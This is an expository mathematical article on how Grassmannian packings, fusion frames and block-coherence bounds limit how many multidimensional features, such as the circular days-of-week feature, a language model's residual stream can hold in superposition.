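# Fusion frames and Grassmannian packings as limits on how many multidimensional features a model can superpose

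## Features, subspaces and the angles between them

A neural network is said to use superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, for example that a text is in French, or that the day under discussion is Tuesday. Most of the theory represents each feature as a single direction in the network's internal space, and some of these directions have to overlap when features outnumber dimensions. Certain features of language models, however, take up a plane or a larger subspace. The theories of Grassmannian packings and fusion frames limit how many subspaces can share a space and how much they must overlap, and these limits hold for every possible collection of subspaces, including those a model learns in training. The theory of Grassmannian packings concerns how to arrange many subspaces of equal dimension so that no two are close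 together; the Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension. The theory of fusion frames studies a collection of subspaces through the sum of the projections onto them.

### Activations and features

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, processes text in small pieces called tokens. At each token position it holds a list of d numbers, the activation vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes a linear projection of this vector as input and adds its output back in, and calls the running sum the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers until one of them cancels it, so the dimensions work like a limited memory. Demand for that memory is high. Halfway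 through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about a hundred to one.

Because of the same linear structure, rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that acts on it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no special meaning, and a useful measure of overlap has to depend only on lengths and angles.

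The definition of a feature is less settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last. The geometry does not depend on this choice, because it starts from a given list of features and describes how they can fit together. But without a settled definition, nobody knows how many features a real model has. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), reports that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into a few components from a large learned dictionary, resolved 13 million features in one model. Olah guesses that the true number is at least a hundred times larger, which would be more than a billion, but this is a rough extrapolation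 from how much the model knows about minor streets and coffee shops in San Francisco.

Such numbers are conceivable only because features are sparse, meaning that nearly all of them are inactive on any given input. In the opening example by Elhage and colleagues, a network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was zero 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to it.

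### A feature that needs a plane

A feature sometimes needs more than one direction, as the days of the week show. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found the seven days arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed by intervention that Mistral 7B uses the circle to work out problems such as which day falls two days after Monday. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day k sits at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

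From here on, a multidimensional feature is one that cannot be split into independent features or into features that are active only at different times. These two coordinates together form such a feature. They are not independent, since knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. They are also active together, since both are nonzero on at least six of the seven days however the axes are rotated about the centre. The circle is a slight simplification. Engels and colleagues note that its radius varies with a further "intensity" direction, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

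This is consistent with the common view that language models represent features linearly. Olah points out in the same Anthropic notes that that view mixes the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they add and scale like vectors. Olah regards the second claim as deeper, and a circle in a plane is compatible with it.

### The model

Adding features together gives a simple formula for the activation vector h:

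h = Σ V_i z_i, summed over i = 1, …, n.

Here d is the width of the space, n is the number of feature subspaces and r is the dimension of each subspace. The columns of the d × r matrix V_i form an orthonormal basis of the i-th subspace, so V_iᵀV_i is the identity. The r numbers in z_i give the value of the feature. For the days of the week, r is 2 and z_i is a point on the circle. An inactive feature has z_i = 0, and s is the number of features active at once. Setting r = 1 gives the familiar case of one direction per feature.

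If nr is at most d, all the subspaces can be mutually orthogonal, and the features don't interfere. For example, a 4,096-dimensional space can hold 2,048 mutually orthogonal planes, and any more would require superposition.

Engineers studied the same formula well before anyone applied it to language models. In *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009) write it as y = Dx, where x is a long vector whose nonzero entries occur in a few blocks and D has fewer rows than columns. Placing the matrices V_i side by side gives D, and stacking the z_i gives x. They aim to recover x from y when D is known. In a trained network the subspaces are usually unknown too, which makes recovery harder, but any limit that holds for known subspaces still applies.

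The formula is also idealised because real features can differ in dimension, and an activation vector may contain a remainder that no feature accounts for. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such a remainder as a separate noise term.

### Principal angles

Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, while two r-dimensional subspaces have r principal angles. Conway, Hardin and Sloane (1996), in *Packing Lines, Planes, etc*, define these angles one at a time. The first, θ₁, is the angle between the closest pair of unit vectors, with one vector from each subspace. Each later angle is the angle between the closest such pair orthogonal to all the vectors already chosen.

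*Constructing packings in Grassmannian manifolds via alternating projection* (Dhillon, Heath and colleagues, 2007) gives a way to compute these angles. Any unit vector in subspace i has the form V_i a, with a of length 1, and any unit vector in subspace j has the form V_j b, with b of length 1. Their inner product is aᵀ(V_iᵀV_j)b. Its largest value is the largest singular value of the r × r matrix V_iᵀV_j, where the singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal axes. The singular values of V_iᵀV_j are therefore cos θ₁, …, cos θ_r. Choosing another orthonormal basis for either subspace multiplies the matrix by a rotation or reflection and leaves the singular values unchanged, which is the invariance needed for the residual stream.

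These angles completely determine the relative position of two subspaces. Conway and colleagues recall that when r is at most d/2, a suitable rotation maps one subspace to the span of the first r coordinate vectors e₁, …, e_r and the other to the span of the vectors cos θ_k e_k + sin θ_k e_{r+k}, for k = 1, …, r.

Comparing many pairs of subspaces requires summarizing each pair's r angles as one number. One such number is the largest cosine of the pair's principal angles. Block coherence, written μ, is the largest value of this cosine over all pairs in the collection, so it records only the worst case. *Dimension-Counting Bounds for Equi-Isoclinic Subspaces* (Iverson and O., 2025) uses the term in this sense. Eldar and colleagues define block coherence as this quantity divided by the block length, so for planes their figure is half of μ. For a single pair, the corresponding distance is the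 sine of the smallest principal angle, which Dhillon and colleagues call the spectral distance.

The squared overlap takes all the angles into account:

squared overlap = cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_r = tr(P_i P_j).

Here P_i = V_iV_iᵀ is the projection onto subspace i, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The chordal distance is √(r − squared overlap), which equals √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_r). *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* (Fickus, Jasper and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the two measures constrain each other. The squared overlap of a pair is at most r times its largest squared cosine, with equality only when all r angles are the same. Two lines (r = 1) have only one angle between them, so the same arrangement is best under either measure.

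### Two pairs of planes

For planes it does make a difference, as a four-dimensional example shows. Let A be the plane with basis vectors e₁ and e₂, B the plane with basis vectors e₁ and e₃, and C the plane with basis vectors (e₁ + e₃)/√2 and (e₂ + e₄)/√2. The matrix of inner products between A and B has a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the matrix between A and C is the identity divided by √2.

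| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines of the principal angles | 1 and 0 | 0.707 and 0.707 |
| Principal angles | 0° and 90° | 45° and 45° |
| Squared overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Chordal distance | 1 | 1 |
| Largest cosine | 1 | 0.707 |
| Dimensions the two planes span together | 3 | 4 |

The pairs (A, B) and (A, C) are equally far apart in chordal distance, but A and B share the direction e₁. If the days of the week occupied A and a second feature occupied B, the activation vector e₁ could mean a day or a value of the other feature, and no method of reading it could determine which. This ambiguity cannot arise with A and C because they meet only at the origin, so every vector in the space splits in exactly one way into a part from A and a part from C.

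The measures agree on the average case but differ on the worst case. The projection onto A of a random unit vector in B has a mean squared length equal to the squared overlap divided by r, which is one half here, and the same holds for C. But every unit vector in C has a projection of length 0.707, whereas the projection of a unit vector in B can be as short as 0 or as long as 1.

The choice of distance also changes which arrangement is best. When Conway and colleagues searched by computer for the best way to place three planes in four dimensions, chordal distance gave principal angles of 60° and 60° between each pair. Geodesic distance, the square root of the sum of the squared angles, gave 30° and 90°. The largest cosine, which measures the worst-case overlap between two planes, is 0.5 in the first arrangement and 0.87 in the second.

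### What overlap does to a readout

Suppose a later layer needs the value of feature i. The simplest way to get it is to project h onto subspace i, which means multiplying by V_iᵀ. Since V_iᵀV_i is the identity,

V_iᵀh = z_i + Σ V_iᵀV_j z_j, summed over the other active features j.

The sum is the interference, and the singular values of its matrices define the principal angles. If every active z_j has length 1, each term has length at most μ, so the sum has length at most (s − 1)μ.

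That ceiling assumes that all the errors point the same way. If the other features take their values independently, with mean zero and no preferred direction in their subspaces (for example, seven equally likely days on a circle), the cross terms cancel on average. The mean squared length of the interference is then the sum of the squared overlaps divided by r, so the typical error depends on squared overlap, while the guarantee depends on block coherence.

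Worst-case interference can be much larger than typical interference. If the planes' principal angles all have cosine 0.05 and 20 features are active, the worst possible interference has length 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, while the root-mean-square value is √19 × 0.05, or about 0.22. Neighbouring days on the unit circle lie 0.87 apart, so picking the nearest day always gives the right answer if the interference is below 0.43. The worst-case bound guarantees this only for nine or fewer active features, but even with 20 active, the chance of misreading the day is roughly one in two hundred under a normal approximation.

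A network can also use a readout matrix other than V_iᵀ, or follow the projection with a nonlinear step that sets small values to zero, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do.

### Three questions about capacity

Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that the literature discusses as the capacity of a residual stream. For subspaces, it helps to separate three questions.

The number of subspaces that can fit depends only on d, r and the tolerated overlap, not on the data or the method of reading. For single directions, this number can grow exponentially with d once a small fixed overlap is allowed, which is why superposition looked plausible in the first place.

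The number of features that can be active at once and still be told apart depends on more than their pairwise overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120° to one another. If the values are never negative and only one feature is active, projecting onto each direction and setting negative results to zero recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and the input looks the same as one with no features at all. The number also depends on how the features are read. For single directions, a fixed linear map that works for every combination of s active features needs a width that grows nearly as s². Sparse optimisation, which searches for the few features that best explain h, works with a width proportional to s, up to a logarithmic factor.

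Storing values is easier for a network than computing new values from them. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for features that are either on or off. A width of order log n is enough to represent n such features. But for certain families of tasks, and under assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

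## Limits on how far apart subspaces can be spread, 1955 to 1996

The limits on how little subspaces can overlap go back to a problem about points on a sphere. In 1955 Rankin asked, in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions*, how many circular caps of a given size fit on a sphere without overlapping. Two caps of angular radius a do not overlap when their centres are at least 2a apart, so this is the same as asking how far apart a given number of points on a sphere can be.

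Write the points as unit vectors v₁, …, v_n in D dimensions. The closest pair is the one with the largest inner product. The squared length of the sum of all the vectors cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

0 ≤ n + Σ v_i·v_j ≤ n + n(n − 1) × (largest v_i·v_j),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different vectors. The largest inner product is therefore at least −1/(n − 1). Fickus and colleagues, who give this proof, add that equality holds only when every pair has exactly this inner product. The points are then the corners of a regular simplex, which is a triangle for n = 3 and a tetrahedron for n = 4. A simplex with n corners needs n − 1 dimensions, so n can be at most D + 1.

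One more point lowers the limit abruptly, because among D + 2 or more unit vectors in D dimensions, at least one pair is no more than 90° apart. Any D + 2 of the vectors satisfy two independent linear relations, and some nonzero combination of these relations has coefficients that add up to zero, so some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two expressions for the same vector w, each a positive combination of different vectors from the set. The squared length of w is then a sum of positive multiples of inner products between different vectors, and since it cannot be negative, those inner products cannot all be negative.

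Any two of the 2D vectors ±e₁, …, ±e_D are at least 90° apart. These vectors are the corners of an orthoplex, which in three dimensions is an octahedron. *Maximal Orthoplectic Fusion Frames from Mutually Unbiased Bases and Block Designs* (Bodmann and Haas, 2016) states the rest of Rankin's result: more than 2D points cannot all be at least 90° apart, and exactly 2D points can be only if they form an orthoplex. In three dimensions, the smallest angle between any two points can be as large as 109.5° for four points and 90° for five or six, but it must be less than 90° for seven or more.

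### Lines

A line through the origin meets the sphere at two opposite points, so arranging n lines is equivalent to arranging 2n points in opposite pairs. Conway and colleagues took up the problem after an oncologist, Julian Rosenman, asked in 1992 how best to separate laser beams that cross at a tumour. They found that requiring opposite pairs usually reduces the largest possible separation. For example, eight points on a sphere can be 74.9° apart, but four lines can be only 70.5° apart.

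L. R. Welch published a limit for the lines themselves in 1974, in a paper on the cross-correlation of signals. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n at least d, the Welch bound is

largest (v_i·v_j)² ≥ (n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

For four lines in three dimensions, the right-hand side is 1/9, which allows an angle of at most 70.5°, and the diagonals of a cube reach it. For six lines, it is 1/5, which allows at most 63.4°, and the diagonals of an icosahedron reach it. For five lines, the formula allows 65.9°, but Fejes Tóth proved in 1965 that the best possible angle is 63.4°, which any five of the icosahedron's six diagonals achieve.

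Equality in the Welch bound requires that every pair of lines have the same angle and that the projections onto the lines add up to a multiple of the identity. The first requirement alone limits the number of lines n, by an argument of Gerzon's that P. W. H. Lemmens and J. J. Seidel reported in 1973. Represent each line by its projection matrix P_i = v_iv_iᵀ and take tr(P_iP_j) as the inner product of two matrices. This inner product is 1 when i = j and some constant c² below 1 otherwise. The n × n matrix of these inner products is therefore invertible, so the projections are linearly independent. Since they are symmetric d × d matrices, which have d(d + 1)/2 free entries, n is at most d(d + 1)/2.

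Iverson and O. list 2, 3, 7 and 23 as the dimensions in which real lines are known to reach Gerzon's count, with 3, 6, 28 and 276 lines. Mathematicians conjecture that there are no others. In 4,096 dimensions the count is 8,390,656, but equal angles are much harder to achieve than this number suggests. Balla, Dräxler and colleagues (2017) proved that for any fixed angle and any sufficiently large d, there are at most 2d − 2 equiangular lines. Only the angle arccos(1/3), about 70.5°, allows that many. The number of lines can grow as fast as d² only if their common angle approaches 90° as d increases.

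### Subspaces with equal angles

Lemmens and Seidel extended the question to larger subspaces in the same year. They considered equi-isoclinic subspaces, for which every principal angle between every pair is the same. If two subspaces are related in this way, each unit vector in one has a projection of the same length onto the other. For n such subspaces of dimension r with common cosine μ, Hoggar, in *New Sets of Equi-Isoclinic n-Planes from Old*, quotes their limit as

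n ≤ d(1 − μ²) / (r − dμ²), as long as μ² is below r/d.

For planes in four dimensions with angles of 60°, μ² is 1/4 and the inequality allows at most three planes. Conway and colleagues found three such planes by computer, so their set is as large as possible at that angle. If μ² is 1/3, the limit rises to four. The limit grows to infinity as μ² approaches r/d, and beyond r/d the inequality does not restrict the number of subspaces.

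Solving the inequality for μ² gives μ² ≥ (nr − d) / (d(n − 1)). For r = 1 this is the Welch bound, which Welch published a year later. In *On Block Coherence of Frames* (2013), Calderbank, Thompson and Xie credit Lemmens and Seidel with essentially proving the general lower limit on block coherence.

Gerzon's argument also applies to equi-isoclinic subspaces, and Lemmens and Seidel sharpened it. If P₁ and P_j project onto two of these subspaces, then P₁P_jP₁ is a multiple of P₁. For an arbitrary symmetric matrix M, P₁MP₁ can be any symmetric matrix on the first subspace, so it has r(r + 1)/2 free parameters. Requiring it to be a multiple of P₁ leaves only one, so there are at most d(d + 1)/2 − r(r + 1)/2 + 1 equi-isoclinic subspaces.

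Iverson and O. improved this in 2025 by imposing the same requirement on three subspaces at once. They proved that each one removes as many dimensions as the first, so that for three or more subspaces

n ≤ d(d + 1)/2 − 3r(r + 1)/2 + 3.

For planes in four dimensions, Gerzon's argument alone gives a limit of ten, the version by Lemmens and Seidel gives eight, and the new one gives four, which is the true maximum. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, the improvement lowers the limit by only four, from 8,390,654 to 8,390,650. It matters more when r is a sizeable fraction of d, but the limit can still be far too high. If r is 2,048 and d is 4,096, the new formula gives a limit of about 2.1 million subspaces, while an exact result for d = 2r gives a maximum of 26.

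The pattern of equal reductions stops at the fourth subspace. If it continued, at most two planes would be possible in four dimensions, but four exist. Imposing the requirement on all n subspaces gives the exact maximum when d = 2r and r is a power of two, but nobody has a general formula for the resulting limit. Iverson and O. also asked whether one dimension beyond 2r would allow more subspaces. It does not when r is even and the common cosine is not 1/2, because all the subspaces lie in a common space of dimension 2r. It can when the cosine is 1/2. For example, five equi-isoclinic planes exist in five dimensions but not in four.

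### Turning subspaces into points

The features of a trained model need not be equi-isoclinic, so a useful limit has to cover every arrangement. Conway and colleagues found one by studying their own numerical results. Their best packings of n planes in four dimensions never had a squared chordal distance above n/(n − 1), and small packings often reached that value. The distances between ten planes matched those between the vertices of a regular simplex in nine-dimensional space, and the distances between eighteen planes matched those of an orthoplex in the same space. The team then wrote a program to find the lowest dimension in which ordinary points could reproduce the distances in each of their packings. That dimension was always d(d + 1)/2 − 1, whatever the value of r.

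Discussions with Colin Mallows led to the explanation, which again uses projection matrices. Replace each subspace by its projection P_i, a symmetric matrix with trace r, and measure lengths with the inner product tr(AB). The squared distance between two projections is then

‖P_i − P_j‖² = r + r − 2 tr(P_iP_j) = 2(r − squared overlap),

which is twice the squared chordal distance. Subtracting (r/d)I from every projection leaves these distances alone and makes every trace zero. Each trace-free matrix has squared length r − r²/d, or r(d − r)/d, so all of them lie on one sphere around the origin. The trace-free symmetric matrices form a space of dimension D = (d − 1)(d + 2)/2, which is one less than d(d + 1)/2.

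Rankin's results now apply without change. On a sphere of squared radius R², the smallest squared distance among n points is at most 2R²n/(n − 1). Putting in the radius and halving gives the simplex bound:

smallest squared chordal distance ≤ r(d − r)/d × n/(n − 1).

At least one pair of subspaces has a squared overlap of r(nr − d) / (d(n − 1)) or more. Fickus and colleagues point out that for r = 1 this is the Welch bound, a connection Conway and colleagues seem to have overlooked. Equality holds when the trace-free matrices form a regular simplex centred on the origin. Every pair of subspaces then has the same squared overlap, and the projections add up to a multiple of the identity, a property called tightness in the theory of fusion frames. Equality also requires n to be at most D + 1, or d(d + 1)/2.

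When n exceeds d(d + 1)/2, Rankin's second result gives the orthoplex bound, which limits the smallest squared chordal distance to r(d − r)/d. Even the best arrangement therefore contains a pair whose squared overlap is at least r²/d, the average for two subspaces chosen at random. For seven lines in three dimensions, the Welch bound would allow a minimum angle of 61.9°, but the orthoplex bound allows only 54.7°, which the best arrangement reaches.

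An orthoplex has 2D corners, so at most (d − 1)(d + 2) subspaces can meet the second bound. Bodmann and Haas showed that a collection can be this large only when r = d/2. The corners come in opposite pairs, and if one corner represents a subspace of dimension r, the opposite corner represents its orthogonal complement, which has dimension d − r. A collection that uses every corner includes both, so d − r must equal r. Conway and colleagues found one such collection, which has 70 four-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions.

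Their results for planes in four dimensions, where the simplex bound ends at 10 and the orthoplex bound at 18, follow the theory closely.

| Number of planes | Limit on squared chordal distance | Best value found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.125 | 1.1231 |
| 10 | 1.1111 | 1.1111 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 |
| 19 | less than 1 | 0.9091 |

A wider search, with d up to 16, r up to 3 and n up to 55, found more than 750 packings that appeared to meet one of the two bounds. Conway and colleagues caution that this count is less meaningful than it looks, because some of the packings may only come close to a bound. For 28 planes in ten dimensions, the ratio to the bound was 0.99999999, which could be a near miss or equality with a small numerical error.

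A packing that is optimal in chordal distance can still be a bad way to store features. The most symmetrical packing of 18 planes meets the orthoplex bound, but some pairs of its planes share a direction, like planes A and B in the earlier example. Its block coherence is therefore 1, the worst possible value.

Both bounds assume that all subspaces have the same dimension, but real features may differ in dimension. Subspaces of different dimensions give trace-free matrices of different lengths, which no longer lie on one sphere. Bachoc and Ehler (2012), in *Tight p-fusion frames*, instead use the eigenvalues of the sum of the projections. If the dimensions r₁, …, r_n add up to m, some pair has a squared overlap of at least (m²/d − m) / (n(n − 1)). This is the formula for equal subspaces with r replaced by the average dimension, m/n. For example, a mixture of three lines to every plane has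 the same limit as subspaces of dimension 1.25. The limit is probably loose for such mixtures, since equality would require two lines to overlap as much as two planes. Bachoc and Ehler also proved that Gerzon's limit of d(d + 1)/2 distinct subspaces still holds when all pairs have the same squared overlap, whatever their dimensions.

### The floor on block coherence

A limit on the worst case follows in one line. No pair has a squared overlap above rμ², and by the simplex bound some pair has one of at least r(nr − d) / (d(n − 1)). Dividing by r gives the block Welch bound:

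μ² ≥ (nr − d) / (d(n − 1)).

This is Lemmens and Seidel's inequality for equal angles, extended to any n subspaces of dimension r. Equality requires the subspaces to be equi-isoclinic and their projections to sum to a multiple of the identity.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by d turns the right-hand side into (nr/d − 1) / (n − 1), which depends on d and r only through their ratio. Planes in 4,096 dimensions therefore have the same lower bound on μ as lines in 2,048. With 10,000 features, μ is at least 0.0197 in both cases. Giving every feature a second dimension raises this bound as much as halving the width of the residual stream.

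The best achievable μ does not always depend on the ratio alone, as Iverson and O. note. Four lines in a plane are at best 45° apart, for a largest cosine of 0.707. Four planes in four dimensions have the same ratio and the same floor of 0.577, and they reach it. The best arrangement of planes is never worse than the best arrangement of lines with the same ratio, because any arrangement of lines in d/2 dimensions yields an equally good arrangement of planes in d dimensions. Hoggar describes the tensor product construction that produces it, which replaces each coordinate of a line's unit vector with that number times the 2 × 2 identity matrix.

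As n grows, the floor rises toward √(r/d), the overlap threshold. The table gives this threshold for two widths, along with the angle whose cosine equals it.

| Feature dimension r | d = 768 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 (87.9°) | 0.016 (89.1°) |
| 2 | 0.051 (87.1°) | 0.022 (88.7°) |
| 10 | 0.114 (83.5°) | 0.049 (87.2°) |

The floor approaches the threshold quickly as subspaces are added. With ten times as many subspaces as could be mutually orthogonal, it reaches about 95% of the threshold. For planes in 4,096 dimensions, the floor is 0.0210 at 20,480 planes, and a billion planes would raise it only to 0.0221. The block Welch bound therefore limits how small the overlap can be but hardly limits the number of subspaces. Far more subspaces fit once the tolerated overlap is slightly above the threshold, but the bound does not determine how many.

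The orthoplex bound makes the threshold an exact floor for every collection of more than d(d + 1)/2 subspaces, because a squared overlap of at least r²/d implies that μ is at least √(r/d). That number depends only on d. It is about 2.1 million for lines in 2,048 dimensions and about 8.4 million for planes in 4,096 dimensions, so the planes again have an advantage in this respect. The 13 million features that Anthropic's sparse autoencoder resolved would exceed both numbers.

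Some arrangements meet the threshold much earlier. Calderbank and colleagues considered groups of subspaces in which the members of each group are mutually orthogonal and together fill the whole space. The squared overlaps between two such groups always add up to d across (d/r)² pairs, so they average r²/d. Two groups are therefore enough to make μ at least √(r/d). For two groups of 2,048 planes in 4,096 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.0221, compared with 0.0156 for 4,096 planes in general, because planes in the same group don't interfere and all the interference is between groups.

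These floors limit how much a simple projection readout can guarantee. For example, a reading of the day of the week is guaranteed to be correct only if the interference is below 0.43. At the threshold for planes in 4,096 dimensions, 20 active features produce interference of at most 19 × 0.0221 = 0.42. With more than 20, a correct reading is no longer guaranteed, even if the subspaces are arranged perfectly. The root-mean-square interference from 20 active features is only about 0.10, under the same assumptions as before, if every pair of subspaces has a squared overlap of r²/d.

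### A limit from linear independence

Block coherence also determines how many subspaces are guaranteed to be linearly independent, meaning that vectors taken one from each subspace can add up to zero only if they are all zero. When k active features occupy independent subspaces, anyone who knows which features are active can recover all their values from the activation vector.

Iverson and O. prove that any ⌈1/μ⌉ of the subspaces (1/μ rounded up) are independent. They use Gershgorin's theorem on eigenvalues, but there is a short direct argument. Suppose that vectors from k different subspaces add up to zero and are not all zero, and let x be the longest. Then x equals minus the sum of the other k − 1 vectors. Each of those has an inner product with x of at most μ‖x‖² in size, so ‖x‖² is at most (k − 1)μ‖x‖². This is possible only if k − 1 is at least 1/μ. The result is exact for three lines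 in a plane at 120° to one another. There μ is 1/2, and any two of the lines are independent but all three together are not.

For planes in 4,096 dimensions with μ at the threshold, the guarantee covers any 46 planes, which together span 92 dimensions. The space has room for 2,048 independent planes, and that many chosen at random are almost surely independent. The guarantee covers far fewer because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the overlaps reinforce one another.

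Read in the other direction, the same result gives a new lower limit on μ. Take one more subspace than ⌊d/r⌋, the ratio d/r rounded down. Their dimensions add up to more than d, so they cannot be independent, and it follows that

μ ≥ 1/⌊d/r⌋

whenever n is larger than d/r and r is smaller than d. For lines this never improves on the Welch bound. For larger subspaces it does so in a few situations, which Iverson and O. list completely. If d is less than 2r, any two subspaces intersect, and the new limit correctly gives μ = 1 where the block Welch bound gives less. It can also be the stronger one when d/r is not a whole number and n is d/r rounded up, or one more than that if the fractional part is large enough. The remaining cases have between five and eight subspaces and a ratio somewhat below 3, or six subspaces and a ratio just under 4. Five three-dimensional subspaces in eight dimensions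 are an example, with a floor of 0.5 where the block Welch bound gives 0.468.

None of this affects planes in 4,096 dimensions, because d/r is a whole number. For ten-dimensional features in the same space, the new limit is stronger only when there are exactly 410 of them, one more than can be mutually orthogonal. In that case it raises the lower bound from 0.0015 to 0.0024.

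## How many subspaces fit at a given overlap, 2002 to 2013

The block Welch bound limits how small the overlap between a given number of subspaces can be. For a neural network, it is often more useful to know how many features the space can hold when a readout can tolerate a block coherence of μ. That number depends on how μ compares with the overlap threshold √(r/d). Well below the threshold, the number of subspaces can only be a small multiple of d/r. At the threshold it can be of order d², and for any fixed μ above the threshold it can grow exponentially with d. The table shows this for planes in 4,096 dimensions.

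| Largest cosine allowed | How many planes fit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 |
| 0.01 | at most 2,575 |
| 0.02 | at most 11,322 |
| 0.0221 (the threshold) | between 4.2 and 16.8 million |
| 0.1 | at least 100 million |
| 0.2 | at least 10³⁵ |

### Up to the threshold

Below the threshold, the block Welch bound extends Lemmens and Seidel's limit on the number of subspaces to every collection:

n ≤ d(1 − μ²) / (r − dμ²).

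With d = 4,096, r = 2 and μ = 0.02, dμ² is 1.638 and the denominator is 0.362, so at most about 11,300 planes fit, five and a half times the number that can be mutually orthogonal. The limit rises steeply with μ, reaching about 233,000 at μ = 0.022. Even closer to the threshold, the formula is no longer useful, and the orthoplex limit of d(d + 1)/2 subspaces, about 8.4 million, applies instead.

At the threshold, any larger collection meets the orthoplex bound exactly, so it has at most (d − 1)(d + 2) subspaces, or 16.8 million for a model of width d = 4,096.

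Explicit constructions come within a constant factor of this. Calderbank and colleagues start from sets of orthonormal bases in which any two vectors from different bases have the same absolute inner product. The tensor product construction that Hoggar describes then turns each vector into a subspace, giving up to (d/r)² subspaces with μ at the threshold. These counts are for complex spaces but carry over to real ones. Treating each complex coordinate as two real coordinates turns a line in 2,048 complex dimensions into a plane in 4,096 real dimensions, and both principal angles between two such planes equal the angle between the original lines. This gives 2,048², or about 4.2 million, planes with a block coherence of 0.0221.

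### Exponential growth above the threshold

Random subspaces are enough to show that the number of subspaces that fit grows exponentially for fixed μ. The following proof combines standard tools and doesn't come from any single paper.

We draw n subspaces of dimension r independently and uniformly at random. For each pair, the largest cosine c is the maximum of aᵀMb over unit vectors a and b with r entries, where M = V_iᵀV_j. There are infinitely many choices of a and b, but we can approximate them with a finite net, which is a set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within a fixed distance, here 1/4, of a member.

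A net of 9^r points is large enough. We can build one by adding unit vectors that are more than 1/4 away from all earlier ones until no more fit. The balls of radius 1/8 around these points do not overlap, and all lie inside a ball of radius 9/8, whose volume is 9^r times that of each small ball. Bodmann's *Random fusion frames are nearly equiangular and tight* (2013) uses nets of this kind to study random subspaces.

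When aᵀMb = c, moving a to the nearest net point changes the product by at most c/4, and so does moving b. Some pair of net points therefore has a product of at least c/2, so if c exceeds μ, at least one of the 9^r × 9^r = 81^r pairs has a product above μ/2.

For fixed net points, the product is the inner product of two independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. The probability that it exceeds t is the fraction of the sphere covered by a cap. When t is at most 0.707, the solid cone joining this cap to the centre fits in a ball of radius √(1 − t²), so the fraction is at most (1 − t²)^(d/2) ≤ exp(−dt²/2). For t = μ/2, the bound is exp(−dμ²/8).

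There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of subspaces, with 81^r pairs of net points for each. Adding up all the chances of failure gives a total below

½ n² × 81^r × exp(−dμ²/8).

This is at most one half whenever

n ≤ exp(dμ²/16 − r ln 9).

A random collection of that size therefore has block coherence at most μ with probability at least one half, so such a collection exists.

The dimension of the features appears only in the term r ln 9, which is subtracted from the exponent, so each extra dimension per feature divides the guaranteed number by nine, however wide the space is. But in the block Welch bound, giving every feature a second dimension has the same effect as halving the width. Making features multidimensional is a severe constraint when the tolerated overlap is near the threshold, and a much weaker one when the overlap is well above it. The capacity theorem that Engels and colleagues proved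 for language-model features also gives an exponential count.

In *Rigorous Restricted Isometry Property of Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Li, Liu and Gu (2018) proved that a random projection into d dimensions very probably preserves all squared chordal distances among n subspaces, up to a small relative error, if d exceeds a constant times the larger of r and ln n. Applying this result to mutually orthogonal subspaces of a much larger space gives n subspaces in d dimensions with a small average overlap. Here too, the sufficient width depends on r and ln n separately, not on their product.

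### How loose the constants are

For planes in 4,096 dimensions with μ = 0.2, the formula guarantees only 345 planes, fewer than can be mutually orthogonal. An easy improvement, which coding theorists call a Gilbert–Varshamov argument, is to choose the subspaces one at a time, adding any subspace that overlaps acceptably with all the earlier ones. Each chosen subspace rules out at most a fraction 81^r exp(−dμ²/8) of all subspaces, so the process cannot stop before the number chosen reaches the inverse of that fraction. This squares the guarantee, to about 119,000. A finer net raises the exponent further, towards dμ²/2, but also increases the multiple of r in the subtracted term.

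For planes no net is needed, because Calderbank and colleagues quote the exact joint density of the squared cosines for two random subspaces. Integrating it for r = 2 shows that the largest cosine exceeds μ with a probability of about

√(πd/2) × μ × (1 − μ²)^((d − 3)/2),

when μ is well above the threshold. Choosing planes one at a time then guarantees the inverse of this number. In 4,096 dimensions that is about 10³⁵ planes for μ = 0.2 and 107 million for μ = 0.1. For μ = 0.05 it is only 42, so the argument is worthless there. The algebraic arrangement of 4.2 million planes remains the larger one until μ reaches about 0.09, four times the threshold.

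These figures also give upper and lower bounds on the overlap needed for a billion planes, roughly the number of features that Olah's guess would imply. Choosing planes one at a time achieves a block coherence of about 0.106, and no arrangement can go below 0.0221. At 0.0221, a projection readout is certain to identify the day of the week correctly with up to 20 active features, but at 0.106 only with up to five.

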